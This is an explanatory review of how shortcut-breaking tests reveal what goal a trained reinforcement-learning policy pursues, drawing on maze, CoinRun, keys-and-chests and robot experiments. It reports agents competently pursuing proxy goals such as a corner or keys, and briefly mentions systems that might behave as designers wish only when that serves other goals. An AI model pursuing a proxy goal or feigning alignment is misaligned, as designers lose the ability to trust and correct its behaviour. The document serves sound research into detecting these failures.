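# Can shortcut-breaking tests reveal the goal of a learned policy? Evidence from toy environments

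## What are goals, shortcuts and probes in a learned policy?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts and receives a number called the reward, and a training procedure adjusts the program so that actions that brought more reward become more likely. This process doesn't produce a description of the program's behaviour, so a designer who watches a trained program collect all the available reward may still not know what it is doing to get it. In a shortcut-breaking test, a researcher changes the program's surroundings so that two explanations of its success predict different actions, and then watches which action it takes.

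The usual illustration is a simulated mouse in a maze. The walls differ from maze to maze, but the only reward is a piece of cheese, which lies in the same corner of every training maze. After enough practice, the mouse reaches the cheese almost every time. It may have learned to go to the cheese, wherever it lies, or to go to the corner, where the cheese happens to be. If the walls and the starting square had also stayed the same, it might have learned only a string of moves, such as six up and four right, which would end on the same square even with no cheese in the maze. A mouse that had learned any of these would earn the same reward in training. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on mazes with new walls each time and the cheese always in one corner. The agents ran to that corner even after the cheese had moved.

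### Reinforcement learning in a gridworld

Researchers study such questions in small artificial worlds because they can change one thing at a time. Many of these worlds are gridworlds, which *Specifying AI safety problems in simple environments* (Leike, Krakovna and Orseau, 2017) describes as chessboard-like two-dimensional grids. The *state* of a gridworld is everything that matters at one moment: where the mouse is, where the cheese is, and which squares are wall. There are usually four *actions* (up, down, left, right), and a move into a wall leaves the mouse where it was. The agent receives a *reward* after each action. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026), for instance, an agent gets +1 for reaching the right object and −0.1 for every other move, and the episode ends after at most 200 moves. An agent that arrives in five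 moves gets a total reward of 0.6, one that takes nine moves gets 0.2, and one that never arrives gets −20.

A *policy* is the learned rule that maps what an agent observes to what it does. It is usually a neural network, and training makes many small changes to the network's numerical weights. "Agent" is a looser term for a policy acting in an environment.

A *level* is one particular layout of the environment, and the *training distribution* is the stock of levels from which training draws, together with how often each kind turns up. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, define the expected return of a policy π in a level θ as

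$$V^R(\pi;\theta)=\mathbb{E}\big[R(s_0,a_0,s_1)+\gamma\,R(s_1,a_1,s_2)+\gamma^2 R(s_2,a_2,s_3)+\cdots\big]$$

Here *s* and *a* are the state and the action, each with the number of its step, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes late reward count for less than early reward. *R* is the reward function, which Abdel Sadek and colleagues also call the "goal". This definition lets us score a single policy twice in the same level, once for reaching the cheese and once for reaching the corner, regardless of which score was used in training. The *intended goal* is the one the designer hopes the reward will make the agent pursue.

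Training uses only returns from the training distribution. The network still produces an action on any other level, but it was never trained on rewards from those levels. Leike and colleagues built a small example in which the agent must reach a green square without stepping into lava. In training, the shortest path runs alongside the lava. In the test, the lava has moved one row and blocks that path, so the agent must take a slightly longer route. An agent that had avoided the lava in training ran straight into it in the test.

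### Two kinds of shortcut

The agent in the lava example kept to a path that used to work, so it would be odd to conclude that it was seeking lava. This is one kind of *shortcut*, which is any regularity in the training environment that a policy can exploit instead of pursuing the intended goal. The policy can do this by following a fixed routine or by pursuing a goal that only resembles the intended one.

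The routine need not be a literal list of moves. *Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) gives a subtler case, a T-shaped maze with one green and one purple goal square. On the starting square, the agent sees a green or purple signal. It must then walk to the far end and step on the goal of the same colour, for a reward of +1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong. The signal appears only at the start, but the agent has a memory and could store it. During training, the agent settles on an upper route after green and a lower route after purple. Its position along the route then indicates the colour, so it can forget the signal and choose each move from its current square without losing reward.

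Suau and colleagues then put ice in the middle of the maze, which made the agent slip from the upper route to the lower one or the other way round, and average reward fell. The goals and the reward rule had not changed. The agent could have walked all of the resulting paths in the original maze, but it had never needed to know what to do on them. The agent's own policy had created the pattern it exploited, because if the agent moved at random, its position would not predict the colour. Earlier researchers had found agents that relied in a similar way on a timer, on their own posture or on the actions they had just taken. A follow-up, *Breaking Habits* (2025), uses the word "habits" for such shortcuts, which work only along the paths that the agent usually follows.

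A *proxy goal* is a goal that earns nearly the same reward as the intended goal in training but leads to different behavior elsewhere. For example, a mouse trained to go to the cheese may learn to go to the corner instead. Moving the walls does not expose this, because the mouse may be able to reach the corner through an unfamiliar maze, from a new starting square, and back out of dead ends. A test has to move the cheese, and even that may not be enough. If the only corridor to the corner runs over the cheese, the mouse picks up the cheese on the way and appears to have the intended goal.

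Abdel Sadek and colleagues make this precise by sorting levels. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the intended goal,

$$\arg\max_{\pi} V^{\tilde R}(\pi;\theta)\subseteq\arg\max_{\pi} V^{R}(\pi;\theta)$$

where the tilde marks the proxy goal. A *distinguishing level* is one in which pursuing the proxy goal can cost reward under the intended goal, for instance a maze with the cheese at the end of a side branch. When distinguishing levels are absent from training, or very rare, the reward gives the training procedure next to no reason to prefer a cheese-seeking mouse to a corner-seeking one.

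In *goal misgeneralisation*, a policy competently pursues the wrong goal outside the training distribution. In *capability failure*, it behaves incompetently there and pursues no goal effectively. Langosco and colleagues regard goal misgeneralisation as potentially more dangerous, because an incompetent agent can only cause accidents, while a competent one can use its abilities to bring about arbitrarily bad states. Both failures can occur even when the reward is correct, as it was for the mouse, which received it only for getting the cheese.

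A policy can be goal-directed and also exploit a shortcut. A policy is *goal-directed* if it changes its means when circumstances change, to reach the same outcome. The corner-seeking mouse does this, with the corner as the outcome, while also exploiting a shortcut. The fixed routine exploits a shortcut without being goal-directed.

Even a routine and a proxy goal can be hard to tell apart in an actual network. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, followed one agent through training in a simplified version of the cheese problem. The cheese lay in the top-left corner in about a third of the episodes and anywhere on the grid in the rest. At first the agent moved up or left with equal probability. Later it headed reliably for the top-left region, passing through the cheese on the way if it could, and finally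 it went directly to the cheese. The early policy looks like a routine of moving up and left, but it could equally be described as pursuit of the corner, because on an open grid those moves end there from any starting square. Only an obstacle that forces a detour would distinguish the two descriptions.

### Three questions about a trained policy

Much confusion about these experiments comes from conflating three questions: whether the policy is goal-directed, if so which goal it pursues, and whether it plans internally, meaning that it works through possible future situations before it acts.

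The corner-seeking mouse shows why knowing that a policy is goal-directed does not tell us what its goal is. It also does not tell us whether the policy plans. Suppose that training in a single maze with 64 squares has stored one arrow for each square, pointing along the shortest way to the corner. A mouse that follows the arrows will reach the corner from any square. By the definition above it is goal-directed with respect to changes of starting square, yet it never looks ahead. A second mouse that searches through possible routes before each move, and chooses the one that ends in the corner, would behave identically in that maze. Failure in a new maze does not show that planning is absent either, because a mouse that searches with a faulty picture of the maze will also go wrong.

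Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, raise a related problem with relying on behaviour alone. An agent that keeps failing to reach a goal may lack the ability rather than the goal. They add that a system with other goals could behave as its designers wish when doing so is useful to it, though this concern applies to systems much more sophisticated than a maze-running mouse.

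The question about planning draws on an idea from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). A *mesa-optimiser* is a trained model that itself searches over options and ranks them by an internally represented objective, called the *mesa-objective*. Training produces this objective without anyone specifying it, and selects it only by the reward it yields on the training distribution. It may therefore differ from what the designer intended without this showing during training. In a new situation, the model would then use whatever skill it has to pursue the mesa-objective.

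Hubinger and colleagues stress that a model is a mesa-optimiser because of its internal computation, not its behaviour. A bottle cap, for example, keeps water in the bottle without searching for ways to do so. Goal misgeneralisation can therefore occur without a mesa-optimiser, so Langosco and colleagues do not claim to have demonstrated one.

### Two meanings of "probe"

Researchers use the word "probe" for two different methods. The older use comes from experiments on animals. In the mid-twentieth century, psychologists disagreed about whether a rat that runs a maze for food has learned a series of responses or has learned where the food is. Goodman (2021), in *Place vs. Response Learning*, describes a test in a plus-shaped maze. The rat always starts from the north arm and always finds food in the west arm. It can succeed by turning right at the crossing or by heading for the food's location,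 and its behaviour in training looks the same either way. The experimenter then runs a *probe trial*, in which the rat starts from the south arm. A rat that has learned the turn goes right again and ends up in the east arm, while one that has learned the location turns left and goes to the west arm.

Both kinds of rat exist. According to Goodman, which kind is more common depends on factors such as the amount of training and what the animal can see around the maze. The probe trial distinguishes following a routine from traveling to a place, which bears on whether the rat is goal-directed. It does not show whether a rat that goes west is after the food or the west arm, because the trial changes the starting point but not the usual place of the food. As with the cheese and the corner, distinguishing the two requires a different change to the maze.

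In work on neural networks, "probe" more often means a small model trained to read information out of a larger one. The larger network turns each observation into long lists of numbers, its *activations*, and the probe learns to predict some fact from them, such as which square holds the cheese. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced the "linear classifier probe" as a tool for studying what each layer of a network contributes. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains probes on about 107,000 recorded steps of play from an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. Arghal and colleagues use both methods on one agent. They reflect and rotate its gridworld and add a key that opens nothing, and they also train small models on its activations. They use the word "probe" only for the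 small models.

From here on, a *probe* is a changed environment in which rival explanations of a trained policy's behaviour predict different actions. The policy gets no further training there, because a mouse that kept training in the new mazes could learn to seek the cheese in them, and the test would then show what it learned in those mazes rather than in its original training. A small model that reads activations is called an *activation decoder*, not a probe.

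The two instruments also have different limits. A probe shows what the policy does in a new situation, but not the computation that produces the behavior. An activation decoder shows that some information is present in the network. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cautions that this does not establish that the network uses the information to make decisions. For example, a decoder might well recover the cheese's position from the activations of a mouse whose only goal is the corner, because the cheese is in the network's input image.

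## How does a probe break a shortcut, and when is its result informative?

To tell a mouse that seeks the cheese from one that seeks the corner, a researcher needs a distinguishing level, where pursuing the proxy goal can cost reward. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also grade such levels by how much reward is at stake. For a level θ, write $\tilde\Pi^*(\theta)$ for the policies that earn the most under the proxy goal, and write

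$$\Pi_C(\theta)=\{\pi:\ V^R(\pi;\theta)\ \ge\ \max_{\pi'}V^R(\pi';\theta)-C\}$$

for the policies whose return under the intended goal falls at most *C* short of the best possible. Then θ is *possibly C-distinguishing* if

$$\tilde\Pi^*(\theta)\not\subseteq\Pi_C(\theta).$$

A level is possibly distinguishing if at least one policy that is optimal for the proxy goal loses more than *C* under the intended goal. With *C* = 0, every level is either possibly distinguishing or non-distinguishing. With a larger *C*, some levels are neither, because pursuing the proxy goal there loses something under the intended goal, but never more than *C*.

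The word "possibly" matters because policies that are equally good at the proxy goal can earn very different rewards under the intended one. For example, a mouse in a maze might be able to reach the cheese in 10 moves, or in 30 if it visits the corner first. In the experiments of Abdel Sadek and colleagues, the cheese is worth 1 on the first move and loses a thousandth of its value with each further move, so the direct route earns about 0.991. Their proxy goal rewards only the first visit to the corner, so a mouse that runs there is optimal for that goal whatever it does next. Under the intended goal, it earns nothing if it stays in the corner and about 0.971 if it continues to the cheese. The level counts as C-distinguishing for any *C* below 0.991 because of the mouse that stays, but a particular corner-seeking mouse might lose only 0.02.

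These definitions are for studying whether training in a level discourages the proxy goal. A researcher testing a finished policy instead asks whether two explanations of the policy predict different behaviour, and one of those explanations may be a fixed routine rather than a goal. In this wider sense, a probe is a distinguishing level for a *named pair* of hypotheses. The same level can distinguish one pair but not another, and for some pairs of goals no distinguishing level exists.

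Langosco and colleagues tested an agent in CoinRun, a video game in which the agent runs from left to right past obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. An agent that runs past a coin in the middle of the level is evidently not seeking coins, but it could be either moving right or heading for the wall. Moving the coin doesn't distinguish between these two explanations, so the researchers made the end wall permeable. An agent heading for the wall should have stopped there or come back after passing through it. The trained agent kept going right all 114 times that it reached the wall.

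### Four policies on one grid

A small invented example shows how the choice of probe decides what a researcher can learn. Take an open grid of 7 × 7 squares, and write (row, column) for a square, with row 1 at the top. In training the agent always starts at (7,1), the bottom-left corner, and the goal always lies at (1,7), the top-right corner. Reaching the goal square counts as a success, whatever brought the agent there. Consider four policies that training might have produced:

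- The *fixed route* makes six moves up and then six moves right, whatever it observes.
- The *corner-seeker* finds a shortest path to (1,7), going around walls if it has to, and takes no notice of the goal.
- The *compass* observes the goal and only makes moves that bring it nearer, as if there were no walls to go around.
- The *planner* observes the goal and finds a shortest path to it, going around walls.

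When moves are equally good, the last three move vertically first, so all four go up the left edge and along the top, arriving after 12 moves. Their rewards and paths are the same, so one could not tell them apart even from a complete recording of the training episodes.

Probe A moves the start to (7,4), in the middle of the bottom row, to test whether the agent has merely memorised its moves. The fixed-route policy still reaches the goal from there, by moving six squares up to the top row and then three right. The other three policies make the same nine moves, so the agent's success does not show which of the four it is following.

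On an open grid, six moves up and six moves right end at (1,7) from any starting square, because the edges stop the agent from going too far. Changing the start therefore can't make the fixed route miss, but counting moves can still expose it. From (5,1), the fixed route takes 12 moves, two of them wasted against the top edge, while the others need 10. A researcher who records only whether the agent arrives will overlook this difference.

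Probe B returns the start to (7,1) and puts the goal at (4,4), the centre of the grid. The compass and the planner go three squares up and three squares right, and reach the goal in 6 moves. The fixed route and the corner-seeker go up the left edge and along the top as before, and never come closer than three squares to the goal.

Probe C puts the goal back at (1,7), starts the agent at (7,4), and fills row 3 with wall except for a gap in column 1. The corner-seeker and the planner reach the goal in 15 moves, 7 to the gap and 8 from there. The compass goes up until the wall blocks it at (4,4), then right to (4,7), directly below the goal. It stays there because the wall is in the way and every open move would take it further from the goal. The fixed route also ends at (4,7), after walls block some of its moves.

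| Policy | Training | Probe A | Probe B | Probe C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed route | 12 moves | 9 moves | misses | sticks |
| Corner-seeker | 12 moves | 9 moves | misses | 15 moves |
| Compass | 12 moves | 9 moves | 6 moves | sticks |
| Planner | 12 moves | 9 moves | 6 moves | 15 moves |

Probes B and C together give each policy a different pair of results. At least two probes are needed, because one pass-or-fail result can divide four candidates into only two groups. Probe C needed both the new start and the wall. The new start alone would have repeated Probe A, and with the wall alone, all four policies would have walked up the left edge and through the gap.

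Under the definitions of Abdel Sadek and colleagues, Probe B is a distinguishing level for "visible goal" and "corner", but Probe C is not, because its goal lies in the corner. Probe C separates policies that can go around a wall from policies that can't, whatever their goals. Langosco and colleagues describe three policies much like the ones here: one that has memorised a path, one that returns to the goal's old position, and one that reaches the goal wherever it lies. The compass is easy to leave out of such a list because it succeeds in every test that moves the goal without adding walls.

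### How much a pass is worth

In the table, every policy either passes a probe or fails it. Real agents are less tidy, and an agent can also reach the goal by accident. The *likelihood ratio* measures how far an outcome should shift a researcher's opinion between two hypotheses. It is the probability of the outcome if one hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the other is true. For hypotheses $h_1$ and $h_2$ and an outcome *o* in level θ, Bayes' rule gives

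$$\frac{P(h_1\mid o,\theta)}{P(h_2\mid o,\theta)}=\frac{P(o\mid h_1,\theta)}{P(o\mid h_2,\theta)}\times\frac{P(h_1)}{P(h_2)}$$

The last factor is the odds before the test. Every policy was certain to succeed in Probe A, so the likelihood ratio for any two policies is 1 and the odds don't change.

Now change one detail of the corner-seeker. Instead of always moving vertically first, it picks at random among all the shortest paths from (7,1) to (1,7). Each such path consists of six moves up and six moves right in some order, so there are

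$$\binom{12}{6}=924$$

of them. In Probe B the goal lies at (4,4), in the middle of the grid. A path crosses that square if its first six moves contain three up and three right, which can happen in 20 ways, and the remaining six moves can then also happen in 20 ways. So 400 of the 924 paths run over the goal. The corner-seeker passes the probe by accident with probability 400/924, or about 0.43. The planner passes for certain, so a pass favours the planner by 924/400, or about 2.3 to 1. Someone who began with even odds should now think the planner about 70% likely.

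Suppose the researcher puts the goal at (7,7) instead, in the bottom-right corner. Only one of the 924 paths runs through that square, the one that goes right six times and then up six times. A pass now favours the planner by 924 to 1. This is 400 times the ratio for a pass in the other test, even though the two tests look equally sensible because both move the goal to a square it never occupied in training.

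A failure at (4,4) is still informative. The planner never misses, so a single miss rules out the planner. Even if the planner missed in 5% of its runs, a miss would favour the corner-seeker by about 11 to 1. A central goal is therefore fairly good for detecting an agent that doesn't seek the goal, though poor for confirming that an agent does.

The figure of 924 depends on exactly how the corner-seeker is described. If it tossed a coin between up and right at each square, rather than choosing among whole paths, it would cross (4,4) with probability 20/64 and (7,7) with probability 1/64, giving ratios of 3.2 and 64. If a corner-seeker reached (7,7) once in a hundred runs for some unrelated reason, the ratio could not rise above 100, however well the researcher had placed the goal. It therefore makes sense to trust the ranking of such ratios more than their size.

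In CoinRun, a randomly placed coin may lie on the agent's way to the right-hand end of the level, so even an agent that ignores coins will collect some. Langosco and colleagues estimated this accidental rate by calculating how often an agent would run into an invisible coin. Without this baseline, a reader might take every collected coin as a sign that the agent was partly pursuing coins. Even agents that had always found the coin at the end in training missed it somewhat less often than the baseline predicted, so the coin may have slightly influenced their path.

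A maze's layout can force an agent to touch an object it isn't seeking. When Langosco and colleagues had an agent choose between two objects, they left out trials where it had to pass through one object to reach the other. In those trials, both hypotheses predict contact with the object in the way, so the likelihood ratio for that contact is 1.

### Why repetition adds less than it seems to

How much evidence repeated passes add depends on where the randomness comes from. If the corner-seeker picks a new path in every episode, each pass at (4,4) multiplies the odds in favour of the planner by 2.3, and ten passes in a row favour the planner by more than 4,000 to 1. But many policies are *deterministic*, meaning that they always take the same action in the same state. If the level is deterministic too, every run repeats the first one move for move. A corner-seeker whose training happened to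 settle on a path through (4,4) will then pass the probe every time, so a hundred passes favour the planner by only 2.3 to 1, the same as one pass.

A second probe with the goal in a new position is much more informative than a repeat of the first. Suppose the agent reaches the goal at (4,4), and the researcher then moves the goal one square down and one square right, to (5,5). A shortest path to the top-right corner only goes up or right, so it can cross one of these squares but not both. If the agent reaches the goal in both levels, it cannot be following one fixed shortest path to the corner. Repeating the first level a hundred times could not rule out that explanation.

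Abdel Sadek and colleagues did something similar on a larger scale. They made 122 levels from one maze, keeping the walls and the mouse's starting square fixed and moving only the cheese. They coloured each square by how well the mouse did when the cheese was there. Some of the maps had what they call "blind spots", cheese positions where the mouse did badly although it did well elsewhere. A test with a single cheese position could have missed the blind spots or landed on one, and repeating it would not have shown which.

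When a policy samples its actions from learned probabilities, repeated runs on one level show how often it passes that level, but not how it behaves in others. Training several agents from different random starting weights shows how often the training procedure produces a goal-seeking policy.

### Why one probe is often half a test

The probes so far have checked whether behaviour changes when it should. If a test checks only whether behaviour stays the same when it should, a policy can pass by ignoring the relevant input altogether. For example, a mouse that can't see would pass a test of whether decoy cheese distracts it.

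In *Perturbot*, a real-world example, Liu, Sima and colleagues (2026) trained a two-armed robot to put a named object into a named container. The policy receives a written instruction, the position of the arms, and images from a camera on a post and a camera on each wrist. It learned by imitating recordings of human operators rather than from reward, but shortcuts arise in much the same way. In the recordings, the target fills the wrist camera's view because the operator is reaching for it, so the robot can learn to grasp whatever is close to its wrist. The operator also always lifts after closing the gripper, so the robot can learn to lift without checking that it holds anything.

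Liu and colleagues describe this in terms of mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Let *d* be the right decision, *s* the shortcut and *e* the evidence that ought to settle the decision. Then

$$I(d;e\mid s)=I(d;e)-\mathcal{R}$$

where $\mathcal{R}$ is the part of the information that *s* already supplies. If the left-hand side is zero in the training data, a policy that knows the shortcut gains nothing by attending to the evidence. This can happen in two ways. The shortcut and the evidence may always agree, as with the object near the wrist. Or the decision may never vary, as with the lift, so that there is nothing for the evidence to settle. More recordings of the same sort change neither. When the team doubled the number of recordings from 500 to 1,000, the robot's success rate rose from 42% to 48%, while the rate at which it went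 for a distracting object fell only from 68% to 66%.

Liu and colleagues built a different pair of tests for each case. In one pair, the object near the wrist camera is a distractor that the robot should leave alone in one test and the object that the instruction names in the other. In the second pair, the gripper either holds an object securely or has closed on nothing. Each test had 50 trials per policy. The table compares a robot with ordinary training, a robot without wrist cameras, and a robot trained with the team's method, Perturbot. That method adds distractors to the wrist images, uses more detailed instructions, and includes recordings of random movements and failed attempts.

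| Policy | Takes the object when told to | Takes it as a distractor | Lifts after a secure grasp | Lifts after an empty grasp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 88% | 68% | 94% | 82% |
| No wrist cameras | 48% | 12% | 90% | 88% |
| Perturbot | 90% | 20% | 92% | 24% |

The robot without wrist cameras takes the distractor least often, but it finds the object in only 48% of trials when the instruction names it. It takes the distractor less often because it has lost information that it needs. With 50 trials, the difference between 12% and 20% is only four trials and could easily be chance, whereas the difference between 48% and 90% is 21 trials.

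The lifting tests can mislead in the opposite way. All three robots lift a secure object in at least 90% of trials, so that test alone would suggest they all handle the grasp correctly. Only the test with an empty gripper shows that two of them lift almost regardless of whether they hold the object. The lifting rate differs between secure and empty grasps by 12 percentage points with ordinary training and by 68 with Perturbot.

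The Perturbot row is weaker evidence about what a robot does in a kind of situation it has never encountered, because that robot had trained on images with added distractors and on recordings in which the gripper closed on nothing. Its good results show that such training can work. The tests of robots with ordinary training are closer to a probe as defined here.

Liu and colleagues also turn the idea of a pair into a single score, which they compute from the policy's predicted movements without running the robot. They edit an observation in a way that should leave the action unchanged, for example by adding an object off the robot's path, and measure the unwanted response *R*. They make another edit that should change the action by a known amount, such as naming a different object, and measure the fraction *S* of that change which the policy carries out. With both numbers limited to the range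 from 0 to 1, the score is

$$GF=\frac{2S(1-R)}{S+(1-R)}$$

A policy that ignores the input has a perfect *R* of 0, but its *S* is also 0, so it scores zero. A policy that reacts to everything may have a high *S*, but its high *R* lowers the score. On the visual version of this score, the robot without wrist cameras gets 0.16, ordinary training gets 0.28, and Perturbot gets 0.62.

The team then compared 36 trained policies to see which measure best predicted failures on the physical tests. The combined score had a rank correlation of 0.72 with good performance on those tests (1 would mean identical rankings). The correlation was 0.44 for stability alone (1 − *R*), 0.38 for responsiveness alone, and 0.31 for ordinary task success, whose uncertainty range included zero. The 36 policies came from only twelve training set-ups, with three runs each, and the same team designed both the score and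 the tests, so an independent check would be useful.

### Checking the probe itself

A failed probe means little if no agent could have passed it. In the mazes of Abdel Sadek and colleagues, each square has a 25% chance of being a wall, so a maze may have no path to the cheese. In such a maze every policy earns zero, and a mouse that seeks the corner scores the same as one that seeks the cheese. To find out how well an agent could have done, the researchers used a shortest-path algorithm to compute the best possible return for each maze. They also trained some agents only on levels with the cheese at a random place, and used those agents' scores as a realistic ceiling for the others.

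A path must also be short enough to complete in the time allowed. If episodes on the 7 × 7 grid ended after the 12 moves that training required, the planner would run out of time in Probe C and look just like the compass. Liu and colleagues dealt with a related problem when they tested whether a simulated robot follows a changed verb, such as "move the stapler" instead of "press the stapler". They used only task pairs in which a scripted expert could carry out both actions from the same starting position.

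Whether the agent can perceive the change is harder to establish. Langosco and colleagues point out that an agent trained with the coin in one place might not recognise it anywhere else. Such an agent would run past the coin, just as an agent indifferent to it would. In the mazes of Abdel Sadek and colleagues, a separate layer of the input encodes the position of the cheese, so the network receives this information. But a network that always found the cheese in the corner during training had no need to learn to use that layer.

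The paired robot tests help check whether the robot can see the distractor, because a researcher can instruct the robot to take the distractor, which it should otherwise leave alone. The Perturbot robot does so in 90% of trials, so it is unlikely to be avoiding the distractor only because it can't see it. This check isn't possible with a mouse in a maze, which takes no instructions.

An agent may also detect a change the researcher did not intend. Liu and colleagues used an image generator to add distractors to their training images, and a policy might have learned to spot traces of the editing. They therefore put real objects in front of the camera for the trials with the physical robot.

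Finally, the agent must still be competent in the changed environment. If a mouse misses the cheese because it got lost, we learn nothing about what it was seeking. Langosco and colleagues therefore counted the episodes in which the CoinRun agent died or got stuck separately from those in which it missed the coin and reached the end of the level. In their verb tests, Liu and colleagues likewise separated trials in which the robot carried out the familiar action from those in which it failed in some other way. With ordinary training, the robot followed the new verb in 36% of trials, carried out the familiar action in 52% and did neither in 12%. The familiar actions are evidence of a shortcut, but the robot could have done neither simply because it lacked the skill.

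When agents did badly under the intended goal, Abdel Sadek and colleagues also checked that those agents still did well on non-distinguishing levels, and scored them on the distinguishing levels against the proxy goal instead. A mouse that rarely gets the cheese but reliably reaches the corner can still navigate a maze.

For a game in which the mouse collects keys to open chests, the researchers could not easily write down a proxy goal, so they counted the keys the mouse was carrying. It could open at most three chests in the test levels, so a mouse with more than three keys was probably collecting them for their own sake. Agents trained only on levels with many keys and few chests were an exception in the check on ordinary competence, because they did poorly when keys were scarce and chests plentiful.

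## What have probes found in agents trained on mazes and simple games?

A shortcut needs a correlation, and there are two common ways for one to arise. The designer may build an environment where two features always occur together, such as the cheese and the corner. Or the agent's own behaviour may create the correlation, as in the T-maze, where the agent's position came to stand for the colour of the signal. Suau and colleagues call the second case *policy confounding*. They define it by comparing what happens when the agent reaches a situation by itself with what happens when someone puts it there. If *L* is the agent's location and π* the trained policy, then in the T-maze

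$$R^{\pi^*}(L=\text{green goal})=+1,\qquad R^{\pi^*}(do(L=\text{green goal}))=\pm 1$$

The trained agent reaches the green goal only after a green signal, so it is always rewarded for arriving there. The *do* operator, from the mathematics of causation, here means placing the agent at a location regardless of the signal. If the signal was purple, an agent placed at the green goal loses a point.

Suau and colleagues built two more gridworlds of this kind. In Key2Door, the agent picks up a key at the start of a corridor and opens a door at the far end. It can't see whether it has the key, but in training it always has it by the time it nears the door, so it can rely on its position instead of remembering whether it picked up the key. The probe starts the agent near the door without the key. In Diversion, the agent observes its row and column. Once it has learned a route along the top row, it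 can ignore which row it is in. A diversion sign then forces it onto the bottom row. The agent fails here even though its current observation contains everything it needs.

The researchers tested the agents repeatedly during training. With PPO, a common method that learns only from episodes of the current policy, probe scores rose at first and then fell once the agent had settled on a route, so an agent that would have passed a probe halfway through training may fail it at the end. DQN, which stores past experience and relearns from it, kept performing optimally when it stored 100,000 steps. In the T-maze, its probe score fell when it stored only the latest 10,000, because nearly all of those came from the same few routes. Replacing 20% of the agent's moves with random ones kept PPO's probe score from falling in the T-maze, but random noise wasn't enough in Key2Door.

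*Breaking Habits* separates this kind of failure, where the agent is on an unfamiliar path through a familiar environment, from failures in environments with different rewards, observations or rules. In the experiments that follow, the designer mostly introduced the correlation on purpose.

### Coins, corners and keys

In September 2019, Matthew Barnett proposed a maze of keys and chests, and Evan Hubinger proposed the maze with its reward in a fixed place. Langosco and colleagues built both, along with the CoinRun experiment, by modifying Procgen, a collection of arcade-like games with automatically generated levels. Their agents saw only the pixels on the screen and learned with PPO. Each result held when the team repeated the training with different random seeds.

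The CoinRun agent earned 10 points for getting the coin and nothing for anything else. Because the training levels varied, it had to learn to handle unfamiliar obstacles and enemies, and it still did so after the researchers moved the coin. But the coin's position never varied in training, so the agent had no reason to look for it. When the researchers placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agent missed it much less often in the test, and higher percentages reduced the misses further.

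In the maze, the preference for the corner was harder to train away. Langosco and colleagues gradually enlarged the region in the upper right where the cheese could lie during training. Once the region was larger than one square, an agent that went only to the corner would sometimes miss the cheese and lose reward. The agents still relied on the location until the region was quite large, which the researchers found somewhat surprising. An agent can therefore keep a proxy goal even when pursuing it sometimes loses reward in training.

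If a policy is simple enough, a researcher may be able to spot a shortcut by reading the policy, without running a probe. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) trains a policy that is a decision tree, a chain of if-then rules that a person can read. It is tested on DistShift, a gridworld where the goal is always in the top right corner and the lava never moves. The rules solve that layout, but a reader can see from them that the agent has not learned to reach a goal wherever it is placed. The Procgen agents are neural networks, so they have no such list of rules to read.

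In the keys-and-chests game, unlike the coin and cheese games, the proxy goal is a means to the intended one. The agent earns reward only for opening chests, and each chest uses up one key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. Test levels had twice as many keys as chests, so the agent needed only half the keys. It still went out of its way to collect them all before opening the last chest, even though the delay reduced the value of the reward. Langosco and colleagues suggest that the agent learned to pursue keys partly because it came across them more often than it earned reward.

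Sometimes the agent even tried to collect the key icons in the corner of the screen, which show how many keys it is carrying, and spent the rest of the episode on this while chests stayed shut. This looks more like an attraction to anything that looks like a key than a sensible plan to stock up on keys.

In CoinRun, the researchers also compared the policy with the *critic*, another part of the same network, which estimates how much reward is still to come. PPO trains the two together and uses the critic's estimates to help train the policy, but the critic plays no part in choosing moves afterwards. They compared the critic's estimates on 950 images from various points in the levels, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference.

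The policy and the critic differed when the wall was permeable. The agent always ran through the wall, but in a typical run the critic's estimate peaked when the agent was just to the left of it, where the coin had usually been in training. The critic's estimates thus fitted the goal "get to the wall", although the policy did not. A researcher who had inferred the agent's goal from the critic would have wrongly predicted that the agent would stop at the wall.

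### How rare can distinguishing levels be?

Making 2% of the training levels distinguishing levels was enough to make a large difference in CoinRun, but Langosco and colleagues did not try smaller shares. Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied this share from 0.001% to 10% in three gridworlds. In Cheese in the Corner, the cheese usually lies in the top left corner of the maze. In Cheese on a Dish, it usually lies on a dish, which can be anywhere, and the proxy goal is to reach the dish. Keys and Chests usually has 3 keys and 10 chests, but its distinguishing levels have 10 keys and 3 chests. After training, the researchers tested each agent on 256 distinguishing levels.

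The first experiments used *domain randomisation*, the standard method, which draws every batch of training levels at random from the same fixed mixture. In Cheese in the Corner and Keys and Chests, agents pursued the proxy goal unless about 10% of the training levels were distinguishing. In Cheese on a Dish, 1% was enough. The CoinRun figure lies between these two, so the share an agent needs evidently depends on the task.

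Training may fail to rule out a proxy goal when only a small share of levels distinguish it from the intended goal. Suppose returns range from 0 to 1 and α is the share of distinguishing levels in training. A policy that pursues the proxy goal perfectly loses at most 1 on each distinguishing level and nothing on the others, so its average loss is at most α. If training stops at some policy whose average return is within ε of the best possible, that policy may be the proxy-seeking one whenever α ≤ ε. With α = 0.01, for example, a mouse that always goes to the corner and ignores the cheese loses at most one hundredth of the available reward.

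The loss can be far larger after training. If a share β of the new levels are distinguishing, and the policy loses more than *C* on each, its average loss is more than β*C*. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy can meet both conditions at once, but their proof doesn't establish whether a network will learn such a policy. This may be why the dish and the corner have such different thresholds.

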